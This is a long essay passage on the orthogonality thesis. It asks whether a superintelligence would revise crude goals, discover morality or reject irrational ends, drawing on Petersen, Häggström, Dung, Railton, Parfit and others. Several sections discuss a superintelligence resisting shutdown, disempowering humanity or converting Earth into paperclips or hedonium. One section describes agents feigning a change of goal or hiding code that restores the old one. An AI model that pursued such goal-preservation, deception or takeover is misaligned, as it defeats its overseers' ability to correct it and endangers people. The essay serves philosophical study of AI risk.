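AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, seems to show that an agent can keep a crude goal. Müller and Cannon agree that AIXI cannot revise its reward function, but for that reason they would not count it as generally intelligent. The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of "intelligent". A machine that could outplan humanity but could not question its goal would be dangerous whatever we called it. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage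 if people designed or used it badly. Their argument would justify a lower estimate of the risk only if machines powerful enough to escape human control also tended to revise harmful goals.

People revise their goals, which might suggest that intelligent machines would too. Häggström thinks people do this more out of confusion than intelligence. They don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced by others. The closest human equivalent he sees to a paperclip maximiser is a heroin addict who robs his poor mother to pay for the next dose.

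A more charitable explanation is that people have many goals at once and the goals conflict. A lawyer who leaves her career to look after a sick parent has weighed some of her desires against others, without needing a standard outside them all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but need not serve all its goals taken together. The same is true of preserving a goal. Someone who wants both wealth and friends may do better on the whole by learning to care less about wealth, if greed keeps driving friends away.

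A machine with many conflicting motives might therefore give up a crude goal after thinking about it. If most capable machines were like this, the practical form of the thesis would be doubtful, because some goals would survive reflection more often than others. But the surviving goals need not be good. For example, a person who is both cruel and compassionate can end the conflict by suppressing the compassion.

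Perhaps nothing can become generally intelligent without being able to question its goals, as a participant suggests in a discussion of *A rejection of the Orthogonality Thesis*. But an agent can be able to question a goal without being disposed to reject it, just as Gandhi can think carefully about the pill and still refuse it.

### Goals that a machine must learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) gives a more detailed reason to expect revision. He starts from Bostrom's view that human values are too complex for programmers to write down, so a machine would have to learn them. Petersen thinks that even "maximise paperclips" has this problem. The goal leaves open whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are only 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also leaves open whether paperclips count if they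 could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people, into more paperclips. A machine that counted only useful paperclips would be much less of a threat.

But learning a final goal seems impossible. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be using some deeper standard, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and he returns to it in *Machines learning values* (2020) as one of the main philosophical problems for teaching AI human values.

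His solution is that people make vague goals more specific by looking for coherence, a good fit among all their goals and beliefs. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value warm company over money. Although we could describe this as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is much the same as choosing a new goal. Coherence can guide this choice without being a goal itself, so the machine can learn without having a deeper final goal.

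One of Bostrom's proposals gives an idea of how such learning might work. The machine considers many possible utility functions and averages them according to how likely each is to be the right one:

U(w) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ is right | w) × Uᵢ(w)

Here w is a possible world and Uᵢ is one of the candidate utility functions. If the machine is 70 per cent sure that staples don't count as paperclips and 30 per cent sure that they count fully, it will value a staple at 0.3 paperclips. As it learns more, it revises these probabilities and therefore what it pursues. Petersen regards this as a form of coherence reasoning, because the machine's beliefs shape its goals and its goals determine what it tries to find out.

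Petersen then argues that this reasoning would lead to ethics. A machine plans for its future selves, and also for copies and successors that share its goals. Software is easy to copy and alter, so there may be no sharp line between a future self and a successor. The machine would see that it is a successor of the people who designed it, and their goals would help it work out its own. It would guess why people want paperclips and settle on making useful ones. Its designers also inherited goals from other people, and Petersen sees no clear place to stop. The machine would end up looking for a coherent goal that took account of everyone's goals, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

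The step back to the designers is the weakest. Goal-content integrity gives the machine a reason to make its successors share its goals, but no reason to adopt the goals of those who came before it. Humans know that natural selection shaped them to leave many descendants, but few make this their aim. Similarly, a machine that read its own code might work out that its programmers had meant something different from what they wrote, but it would correct the mistake only if it already cared what they meant.

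The averaging formula doesn't avoid Hume's dilemma either. The builders have to supply a criterion for what makes a utility function the "right" one, and if they choose badly, the machine will use all its intelligence to learn the wrong goal. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify this criterion. He also acknowledges that coherence alone is not enough, because a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

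Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be extremely ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument requires several plausible claims to all be true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument therefore does not refute the logical form of the thesis, and it bears on the practical form only if powerful machines have to work out their goals by this kind of reasoning.

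### When changing a goal pays

Even a perfect paperclip maximiser would change its goal in some cases. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser, and every paperclip the captor comes across, unless the maximiser adopts its goal. If the maximiser complies, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it complies, so it rewrites its goal. Under some decision theories, it should refuse, because an agent known to ignore threats receives fewer of them.

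*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes many cases in which an agent would have reason to change its utility function. Three conditions usually have to hold: the agent expects the change to turn out better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. If they could not observe it, the change would not affect their behaviour.

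Promises are a simple example. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wants help from Alice. Her help would bring it 100 paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with 30 fewer. Once she has helped, it would do better to break the promise and keep all 100. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so it gets nothing. If it visibly rewrites its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, Alice will trust it and it will end up with 70. The change serves the original goal, although the agent will afterwards care about something besides paperclips.

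Such changes need not make the agent nicer. It might make itself a more convincing blackmailer, or give itself a horror of accepting less than $80 when bargaining with another agent over how to split $100. It might pretend to change, or hide a program in its code that later restores the old goal. In one strange example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies gives itself a hatred of green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

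Miller and colleagues regard these cases as exceptions to the thesis because an agent's intelligence would affect which changes it makes. The cases do not refute the logical form, since an agent in a different environment could keep its goal, but they are more of a problem for the strong form. If an agent could survive among rivals only by giving up some of its concern for paperclips, a pure paperclip maximiser would be harder to keep running there than the difficulty of making paperclips would suggest. Miller and colleagues think that if competition were so fierce that any small disadvantage was fatal, all the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, one designed almost entirely to influence other agents.

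This gives humans little protection. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would not need anyone's trust, so it would not have this kind of reason to change. A weaker agent would adapt to whichever agents could help or harm it, and those might be other machines.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes goal revision as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path could end at almost any goal. If there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, all paths would end at the same one. There might also be a moderate number of endpoints, some good for humans and some bad. Developers could then give a machine an imperfect starting goal, as long as its own reasoning would lead it from there to a good endpoint.

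## Would it discover morality and act on it? The paperclip maximiser that studies ethics

A paperclip maximiser would have good cause to study ethics, because knowing what people think is right would help it to bargain with them or deceive them. The argument that it could not learn all this and carry on making paperclips has four premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
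2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Knowing them would give it a motive to act on them.
4. That motive would outweigh its other goals.

If all four are true, a superintelligence will act morally whatever goal it started with.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four challenges to the usual account of what a superintelligence would want, and found all four "far from conclusive". In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, he calls the argument from moral realism the Moral Realism Tall Order, because it needs several disputed philosophical views to be true together. If they were, he remarks, the laws of the universe would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter will work for the good. He doubts that we live in such a benign universe.

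The LessWrong post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that, if moral realism is true, superintelligent agents will probably be moral. It claims that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals, so superintelligent agents will probably have goals that fit their moral beliefs. The post targets Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. It concedes that the argument does not refute the logical form of the thesis, because a tendency allows exceptions. The argument would refute that form only if its last three premises held for every possible superintelligence.

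The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog made a similar case in 2023, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*. He thinks a machine vastly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He gives moral realism an 85 per cent chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent, and he still sees an 8 per cent chance that AI will end humanity.

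### Are there moral truths, and would a machine find them?

Moral realism, the first premise, is a respectable view. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study what morality is rather than which acts are right, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 25.88 per cent favoured anti-realism. However, a majority of experts is weak evidence on a question that nobody knows how to test.

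Bentham's Bulldog uses a wager to raise his probability for moral realism. If realism is false, he says, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died, and we can ignore the possibility that realism is false. He gives this reasoning a 50 per cent chance of being sound, so he adds half of the remaining 15 per cent to his original 85 and arrives at 92.5 per cent for realism. This is a mistake, because a wager might give us a reason to act as if there were moral truths, but it cannot make it more likely that there are some for a machine to find. Yudkowsky's 1997 argument relied on similar reasoning about the meaning of life.

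The wager also assumes that nothing matters unless realism is true, and many anti-realists disagree. Häggström, one of the doubters, says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the realists' account of morality but is as certain as they are that it is wrong to stomp on babies.

Bentham's Bulldog defends the second premise by comparing moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine could hardly take over the world without calculus, yet mathematical facts, like moral ones, can't be seen or touched. If the machine can work out the mathematical facts, he argues, it can work out the moral ones too. He grants that we can imagine a brilliant machine that gets only morality wrong. But he replies that we can also imagine one that rejects evolution and reasons perfectly about everything else, and we don't expect such a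 machine to exist.

The comparison leaves out the consequences of the errors. A paperclip maximiser that gets its calculus wrong will build factories that don't work, so it has a reason to find and correct the error. It has no such reason if it is wrong about whether paperclips are worth making, because that error doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can still accept the second premise. Dung agrees that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at saying what one ought to do and at writing ethics papers. He thinks the argument fails at the next step.

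### Knowing without caring

According to Dung, critics overlook that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals and is compatible with moral reasoning improving with intelligence. A machine could reason very well about morality without wanting to act on its conclusions. Häggström's Go player, for example, could agree that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments and still care only about Go.

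A realist can answer that the machine has learned the wrong kind of fact. It knows that killing breaks a commandment, but it has not yet judged that killing is wrong. According to moral internalism, sincerely making such a judgement necessarily brings some motivation, or reason, to act on it. Externalists think that someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and be completely unmoved. In the PhilPapers survey, 41.18 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, compared with 44.80 per cent for externalism.

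Even internalists often accept only a weaker view, which Dung calls conditional internalism. It can be written as:

Necessarily, if someone sincerely judges that she ought to do X and meets condition C, she has a reason or is motivated to do X.

Condition C might be psychological normality or practical rationality. Someone who doesn't meet it, such as a person with severe depression, may judge that she ought to ring a friend and feel no pull to do it. If C is psychological normality, a machine may never meet it. Calling something a "reason" also doesn't guarantee that it motivates, since smokers can have an excellent reason to stop without being moved by it.

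Dung therefore grants his opponents the strong version of internalism, on which moral judgements motivate unconditionally. He thinks it still doesn't help them, because of how internalists treat the amoralist. Externalists offer as a counterexample a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice, but never feels the slightest inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists usually reply that she isn't making sincere moral judgements, rather than that she couldn't exist. Perhaps she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory, or hasn't fully mastered moral words.

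Suppose a paperclip maximiser in her place explains clearly why killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but not that it would have stopped, which Dung calls "not comforting."

His reply shows that "know" is ambiguous. If knowing moral truths means being able to give the right answers, then intelligence may well bring that knowledge, but internalism doesn't guarantee that the knowledge will motivate. If it means making sincere judgements, which include a motive, then the third premise is true by definition, but we no longer have grounds for thinking that intelligence is enough to produce such judgements, as the second premise requires. The argument needs "know" to have the same meaning in both premises. Müller and Cannon found the same kind of fault in the case for AI risk.

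A critic's better argument would be that whatever the amoralist lacks also makes her worse at other kinds of thinking. This is a claim about how minds work, so evidence could support it. The critic could instead count sincere moral judgement as an intellectual achievement that any true superintelligence must be capable of. But then, as with Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence", a machine could be dangerous without meeting the definition.

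### Feeling another's pain

The philosopher David Pearce argues that knowledge can motivate moral action, and his argument doesn't depend on the meaning of moral words. He made it in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), part of which reappeared as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019). People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a far more powerful version of this ability, which understands everyone's experiences from the inside. It could not wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel their pain as its own. On his view, a sociopath who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care has failed to grasp an objective feature of the world.

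This is a plausible account of why a creature with such an ability would be kind, but Pearce exempts machines that have no experiences, which he calls "zombies". He says a zombie AI might fill the universe with suffering without any insight into what it was doing. He wrote in 2012 that digital computers were still zombies, as far as anyone could tell, and that nobody knew how to change that. If he is right about computers, his argument doesn't apply to the machines that most people in this debate are worried about.

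G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the 2019 excerpt, objects that Pearce relies on how humans understand each other, by reusing the machinery of their own feelings. A machine might use a detailed model of the nervous system to predict what a person in pain will do, without feeling pain itself. If completely understanding a desire meant sharing it, anyone who completely understood a creature that longed for paperclips would have to start making them. Pearce can reply that prediction is not full understanding, but even if he is right, prediction is all a machine needs to defeat people.

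Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an unfeeling machine might try to become conscious, just as we would want to try a feeling called "shmeasure" if many aliens told us it was good, and perhaps the only good thing. But we would want to try it because we already want good experiences. A paperclip maximiser would try to become conscious only if it expected this to produce more paperclips.

### Would the moral motive win?

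Suppose that the machine does make a sincere moral judgement and that it does feel some pull. The LessWrong post admits in a footnote that such a motive could be outweighed, so that even a perfectly rational agent might not be moral. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let the machine value each action at

V = C + w × M

where C is the number of paperclips the action produces, M is its moral value, and w is the number of paperclips the machine would give up for one unit of moral value. Suppose that it would give up 10¹⁵ paperclips to spare humanity. If it could make 10¹⁷ more by using the Earth and everyone on it, it will do so. If it has other planets to mine and the Earth would add only 10¹⁴, it will leave us alone. A weak moral motive might therefore be enough for a machine that could spare humans cheaply. It would be least reliable while humans were still able to switch the machine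 off, because sparing them would then put all its future paperclips at risk.

Bostrom argues that standing desires could override moral beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog replies that developers don't know how to write such desires into a machine, and that if they did, they could write in good ones. But training might produce an overriding desire that nobody chose. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that people overcome strong instincts by reflection, as when they learn to distrust their disgust. He thinks a paperclip enthusiast who felt pleasure for the first time would see that it was better than paperclips.

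Dung proposes that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not reason themselves out of. The comparison is imperfect because hunger strikers override their hunger for a cause. But their cause gives them a competing motive, and a machine with only one final goal would have none unless the moral judgement itself supplied it.

A commenter under the LessWrong post argues that even if agents converge on the moral truth and obey it as their intelligence increases without limit, a machine just intelligent enough to disempower humanity could still be far from that limit.

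### Are more intelligent people better people?

Both sides appeal to humans, the only highly intelligent agents with a long record of moral conduct. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) argues that moral learning and general learning may have a common root. Infants must learn to predict the people around them, and by nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do. To predict well, they have to represent other points of view as well as their own. Children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful, even though adults in many societies give little direct moral instruction. Railton thinks that if a machine learned ethics in this way, it might be impossible to remove its ethical sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

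He finds support in research on psychopaths, who show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others. These deficits make it hard for them to keep to long-term plans. One of the studies he cites, on psychopathic men, found deficits in general mental ability but not in the perception of emotion. This fits his claim about intelligence and counts against the view that callous people simply fail to notice what others feel.

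Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But he argues that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one, and that no known human society consists mainly of people who play trust games as Machiavellians do. Self-driving cars that shared their data, for instance, would all learn to drive safely much faster than if each used its data against the others.

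A superintelligence could have these advantages without caring about humans. It could copy itself, and copies with the same goal could share everything they learned and trust each other completely. Railton describes a machine with artificial empathy as one that models what others want and also gives their goals some weight for their own sake. Modelling what others want helps with almost any task that involves people, but he hasn't shown that a machine skilled at this will come to give their goals such weight, and the human exceptions suggest that it need not. Greene (2017), replying to an earlier statement of Railton's optimism, adds that very sophisticated learning can still produce systematically misguided moral intuitions.

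In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson supports his view of education with history, crediting education with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He accepts that there could be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, just as there are brilliant people who care mostly about heroin, but thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If he is right, both the strong and practical forms of the orthogonality thesis are false.

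Aaronson's main example is the Second World War, which he describes as a civilisation-scale test of orthogonality. He says that most academics who supported the Nazis were mediocrities, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and that the Allies attracted better scientists partly because they were the more moral side, which helped them win. But many of those scientists were Jews whom the Nazis would have murdered, so they needed no special moral insight to choose a side. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists too. Aaronson has since become less sure of his judgement about AI risk in general. In a later post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written when he was about to debate orthogonality with Soares, he says that Yudkowsky and Soares saw further ahead than he did and that the least he can do is update.

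If learning about morality made people behave better, professors of ethics should be unusually good. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years testing this. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral views. But a draft of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), found no issue on which they behaved significantly better than both other groups.

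Eating meat is the clearest case. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their previous evening meal.

People flatter themselves in surveys, so the researchers also looked for direct evidence of behaviour. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* describes a search of the public voting records of five US states for the names of professors at nearby universities. The researchers also looked at missing library books. *The Behavior of Ethicists* reports that 66 of 778 ethics books (8.5 per cent) were missing, compared with 52 of 910 other philosophy books (5.7 per cent). Nobody knows who took them, and students borrow ethics books too. Of 136 people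 questioned at a philosophy conference in 2007, only 35 per cent thought that ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, while 46 per cent thought they behaved about the same and 19 per cent thought they behaved worse.

These studies fit Dung's point well, since years of moral study seem to have changed what the ethicists said more than what they did. They don't test the effect of intelligence, because the comparison groups were also professors and presumably just as clever. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the ethicists had ordinary consciences, but their extra knowledge still made no measurable difference to their conduct.

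### Multiplying the premises

Because the argument needs all four premises, its probability is the product of theirs, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. As an illustration, let the survey shares stand in for the probabilities of realism and of moral motivation. Suppose also that a superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of discovering the moral truths, and that a moral motive has a 50 per cent chance of winning:

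0.65 × 0.80 × 0.41 × 0.50 ≈ 0.11

So on these figures there would be an 11 per cent chance that a superintelligence must become moral by this route.

The calculation treats realism and internalism as independent, but Dung warns that they are not, because realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. If only 30 per cent of realists were internalists, the result would fall to about 8 per cent. The survey shares Dung reports don't determine how many philosophers accept both views. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from 6.5 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) to 41 per cent.

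The figure for motivation is also generous. It rests on the assumption that if internalism is true, a machine that can answer moral questions will have moral motives, which Dung denies. The share of experts who hold a view is also only a rough guide to the chance that it is true.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that someone 99 per cent sure of doom should drop to about 50 per cent if they find his philosophical views plausible. That would require the four premises to have a joint probability of about one half, or about 84 per cent each. Few people who have looked at the dispute over internalism could be that confident about the third. With the 8 per cent figure, someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent should lower it to about 18. Häggström, who doesn't assign probabilities to the individual premises, similarly concludes that the argument reduces the risk but not to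 zero. He puts the risk to human existence from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

A low result does not mean that a superintelligence would probably be immoral. Its builders might give it good goals, in which case it would not need to discover them.

### Would the moral truth favour human survival?

Anyone who takes comfort from the argument usually relies on an unstated fifth premise, that a machine obeying the moral truth would let humanity live. Many moral views do forbid killing people to make room for something better. If we give this premise a 70 per cent chance, the 8 per cent falls to about 5.

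Pearce expects full-spectrum superintelligence to be benevolent, but he finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth in their present form. He thinks it would not wantonly hurt us, but it might rebuild our matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel".

Häggström discusses a harsher possibility that Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would use our atoms to make hedonium.

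Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if it is objectively good to kill us, we should be killed. Dung agrees that we probably ought not to resist. They may be right about what we ought to do, but people who ask whether AI threatens human existence want to know whether humans will survive, and in this scenario they will not. We might not even recognise the reason for killing us as a good one because, as a commenter under the LessWrong post points out, if our present moral beliefs are badly wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us.

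Bostrom proposed a compromise for this case. We could keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the machine convert the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium, which is matter organised to produce pleasure. But this would work only if we could give a superintelligence a goal that departed from the moral truth. If every superintelligence had to discover the moral truth and act on it, the machine would convert the Milky Way as well.

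## Are some goals irrational? The man who ignores future Tuesdays

A goal can seem irrational even if it wrongs nobody. If reason ruled out some final goals, a superintelligence might drop them without discovering any moral truth. The standard philosophical example of such a goal comes from Parfit (1984), who imagined in *Reasons and Persons* a man who cares equally about the pleasures and pains of every future day except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday, so when he plans ahead he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Nothing further explains his indifference.

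### Can reason judge ends as well as means?

Parfit considered the preference irrational in itself. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he says that the agony is much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and that its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. The blog post *Examples of irrational desires* (2007) calls the preference arbitrary because it treats like cases differently. It also mentions Parfit's "Within-a-Mile" altruist, who cares about other people only if they are less than a mile away.

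Followers of Hume deny that reason can condemn either man, because they think it judges only beliefs and means. A commenter on Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) points out that someone who wants to drink a glass of gin will lose the desire on learning that the glass contains petrol, but that desire depended on a false belief. A desire to watch the late show every night can also be irrational if it gets in the way of things that matter more to the viewer. The philosopher Donald Hubin calls a desire noninstrumentally irrational if it can be criticised without relying on such effects. Parfit criticises the Tuesday man in this way, and a strict Humean thinks no such criticism can succeed.

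Parfit's general claim is that there are truths about what we have reason to want, and that these reasons do not come from our desires. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out Parfit's "Agony Argument" for this claim. According to the argument, everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and theories that derive all reasons from the agent's desires are false because they cannot account for this reason. Sobel criticizes the argument but accepts that everyone has this reason, so the dispute is over whether a desire-based theory can account for it.

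Arbitrary preferences about time are harder to identify than they seem. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours. Most would not call this irrational, although it means preferring more pain because of when it happens. In the 1995 interview, Parfit doubts that even this preference is justified. If he is right, nearly everyone has an unjustified attitude to pain, and that attitude hasn't stopped humans from becoming very good at science and engineering.

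Parfit's theory also does not predict that a machine would give up an irrational goal. Moral internalists hold that moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who have them, but Parfit thinks that beliefs about reasons of any kind may fail to motivate. An example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard persuaded him of this. A woman too depressed to care about anything can still believe that she has a reason to act, because she will regret it later if she doesn't.

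Korsgaard, following Kant, tries to derive reasons from what it is to be an agent. She argues that a person who acts on a desire treats it as a reason, and in doing so values her own capacity to choose ends. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires her to value it in them too. If this works, every agent is committed to morality, whatever it wants. Many philosophers doubt the step from one's own capacity to other people's. David Enoch's objection matters more for machines. He argues that even if nothing counts as an agent without these commitments, something could lack them and still do almost everything that agents do. He calls such a thing a "shmagent". A paperclip maximiser might be one, since it can compare plans by the number of paperclips they produce without considering whether its desire for paperclips is a reason.

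### What a Kantian should expect of a superintelligence

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what would follow if a Kantian view were right, on which greater intelligence brings greater rationality and a fully rational being is fully moral. Machines that designed ever more intelligent successors would then produce ever more moral ones, so an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion. Later systems would also be harder to control, because they might reject as irrational the values their builders gave them.

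Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, though he isn't certain of it, and notes two ways to block the conclusion. A system may be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's "rationality" may already include morality, in which case we have no reason to expect intelligence to bring rationality in that sense. The essay from Oxford University Press similarly concedes that a short-sighted machine could be extremely efficient at changing the world to suit its desires without any rational sophistication, and that Kantian convergence would not apply to it.

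The essay also warns that convergence might be bad for us. A superintelligence built to be friendly might come to understand why the universe exists, adopt some cosmic purpose and conclude that humans do not matter, which could leave us worse off than if we had never tried to make it friendly. This warning relies on the claim that only a rational agent, which understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and experiences, could reliably help us. The essay doesn't show that help requires such understanding. But it is right that "rational" values need not be human ones, so being a Kantian is not in itself a reason to worry less about AI.

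### Which Tuesday man can a trader exploit?

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man. She holds that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values. On this view, if he can remain indifferent to Tuesday pain without contradicting himself, he has no reason to avoid it. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which argues against her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports that she distinguishes two versions of him.

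In one version, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it and tries to cancel. Street compares his earlier and later selves to parties at war. In the other version, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. She thinks this man may feel the pain without suffering from it in the ordinary way, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If so, he is less obviously irrational.

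Some numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose that either man faces 1 unit of pain on Wednesday, and that he would pay up to $1 to avoid each unit of pain he cares about. On Monday, a trader offers to replace the Wednesday pain with 100 units on Tuesday, for a fee of 50 cents. Both men accept, because each gets rid of a pain worth $1 to him and takes on one that he doesn't care about. On Tuesday, before the pain begins, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for $90. The man whose preferences have changed now compares 100 units today with 1 unit tomorrow:

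100 − 1 − 90 = 9

He gains the equivalent of $9 by his new preferences, so he pays. The man who is always indifferent gives today's pain no weight:

0 − 1 − 90 = −91

He refuses, and would refuse even if the reversal were free.

| Version | Monday's offer | Tuesday's offer | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences change at midnight | Pays 50 cents | Pays $90 | 1 unit on Wednesday, as at the start, and $90.50 poorer |
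| Always indifferent to Tuesdays | Pays 50 cents | Refuses | 100 units on Tuesday, none on Wednesday, 50 cents poorer |

If the trader came back every week, the first man would lose $4,706 a year and gain nothing. The second man ends up in agony, but by his own standard he has made a good bargain. He accepts a trade only if it improves his position by one unchanging standard. No series of such trades can leave him with the same pains and less money, because that would be worse by the same standard.

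Foresight could protect the first man too. On Monday he can predict that he will pay to reverse the exchange and will miss the money on later days, so he should refuse the first offer. He could also make an agreement that he cannot cancel. Rewriting his own preferences, if he could, would work better. He never cares about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would gladly remove the concern he will feel when each Tuesday comes, which would only spoil his plans. That would make him the second man. Greater intelligence would therefore help him become consistent without giving him a reason to care about future Tuesdays.

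Ordinary people reverse their preferences too. Parfit gives the example of deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, then preferring, when the moment comes, to ease it off hair by hair. This happens because our concern for the future falls most steeply over the first stretch of time. Someone whose concern halved with every month of delay would also be biased towards the near, but his preferences would not reverse. He would count a reward in May twice as heavily as an equal one in June, whether he was choosing in March or in April. So we can't judge whether a preference is exploitable by how strange it is.

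The blog post accepts that Street's calm man seems sane, but doubts that he really has Parfit's preference. His pain feels different on Tuesdays, so even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he no longer minded pain. The post therefore imagines a man whose mind works the same way every day, and who ignores future pain on a Tuesday because it is on a Tuesday. It also offers Street's man a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that may also convince him it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

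This is a good objection to her claim that he is sane. But a man who always chose Tuesday would be consistent, so the trader could not take his $90. Such a man might be deeply irrational even though he loses nothing by his own standard.

### What an objector must show

Bostrom doesn't need to settle whether Parfit is right, because the Tuesday man could lack some sensitivity to "objective reason" and still plan impeccably, which would make him very powerful.

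Some philosophers instead use "thick" definitions of intelligence or rationality, which require an agent's ends to be reasonable. Yudkowsky replies in the Arbital entry that renaming an agent doesn't weaken it. A paperclip maximiser that can build Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star and collect its energy) can do so whether or not we call it intelligent. The same reply applies to anyone who calls it a mere shmagent, or who says that it lacks general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense.

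Defenders of orthogonality can't settle the question by definition either, since the same entry says that the thesis is meant to be true in practice, not because of a convenient definition of the problem an agent solves. An objector therefore has to show that an irrational final goal makes an agent less capable. With the same resources, an agent with that goal would predict less accurately, plan less well, or have more trouble keeping its goal and building successors that share it.

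The size of the loss matters too. In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and have about the same technology. Christiano had in mind a stricter test, which requires the gap to shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. A permanent 5 per cent loss would fail this test but offer little reassurance, because a machine far more capable than humans could still overpower them with 5 per cent less ability.

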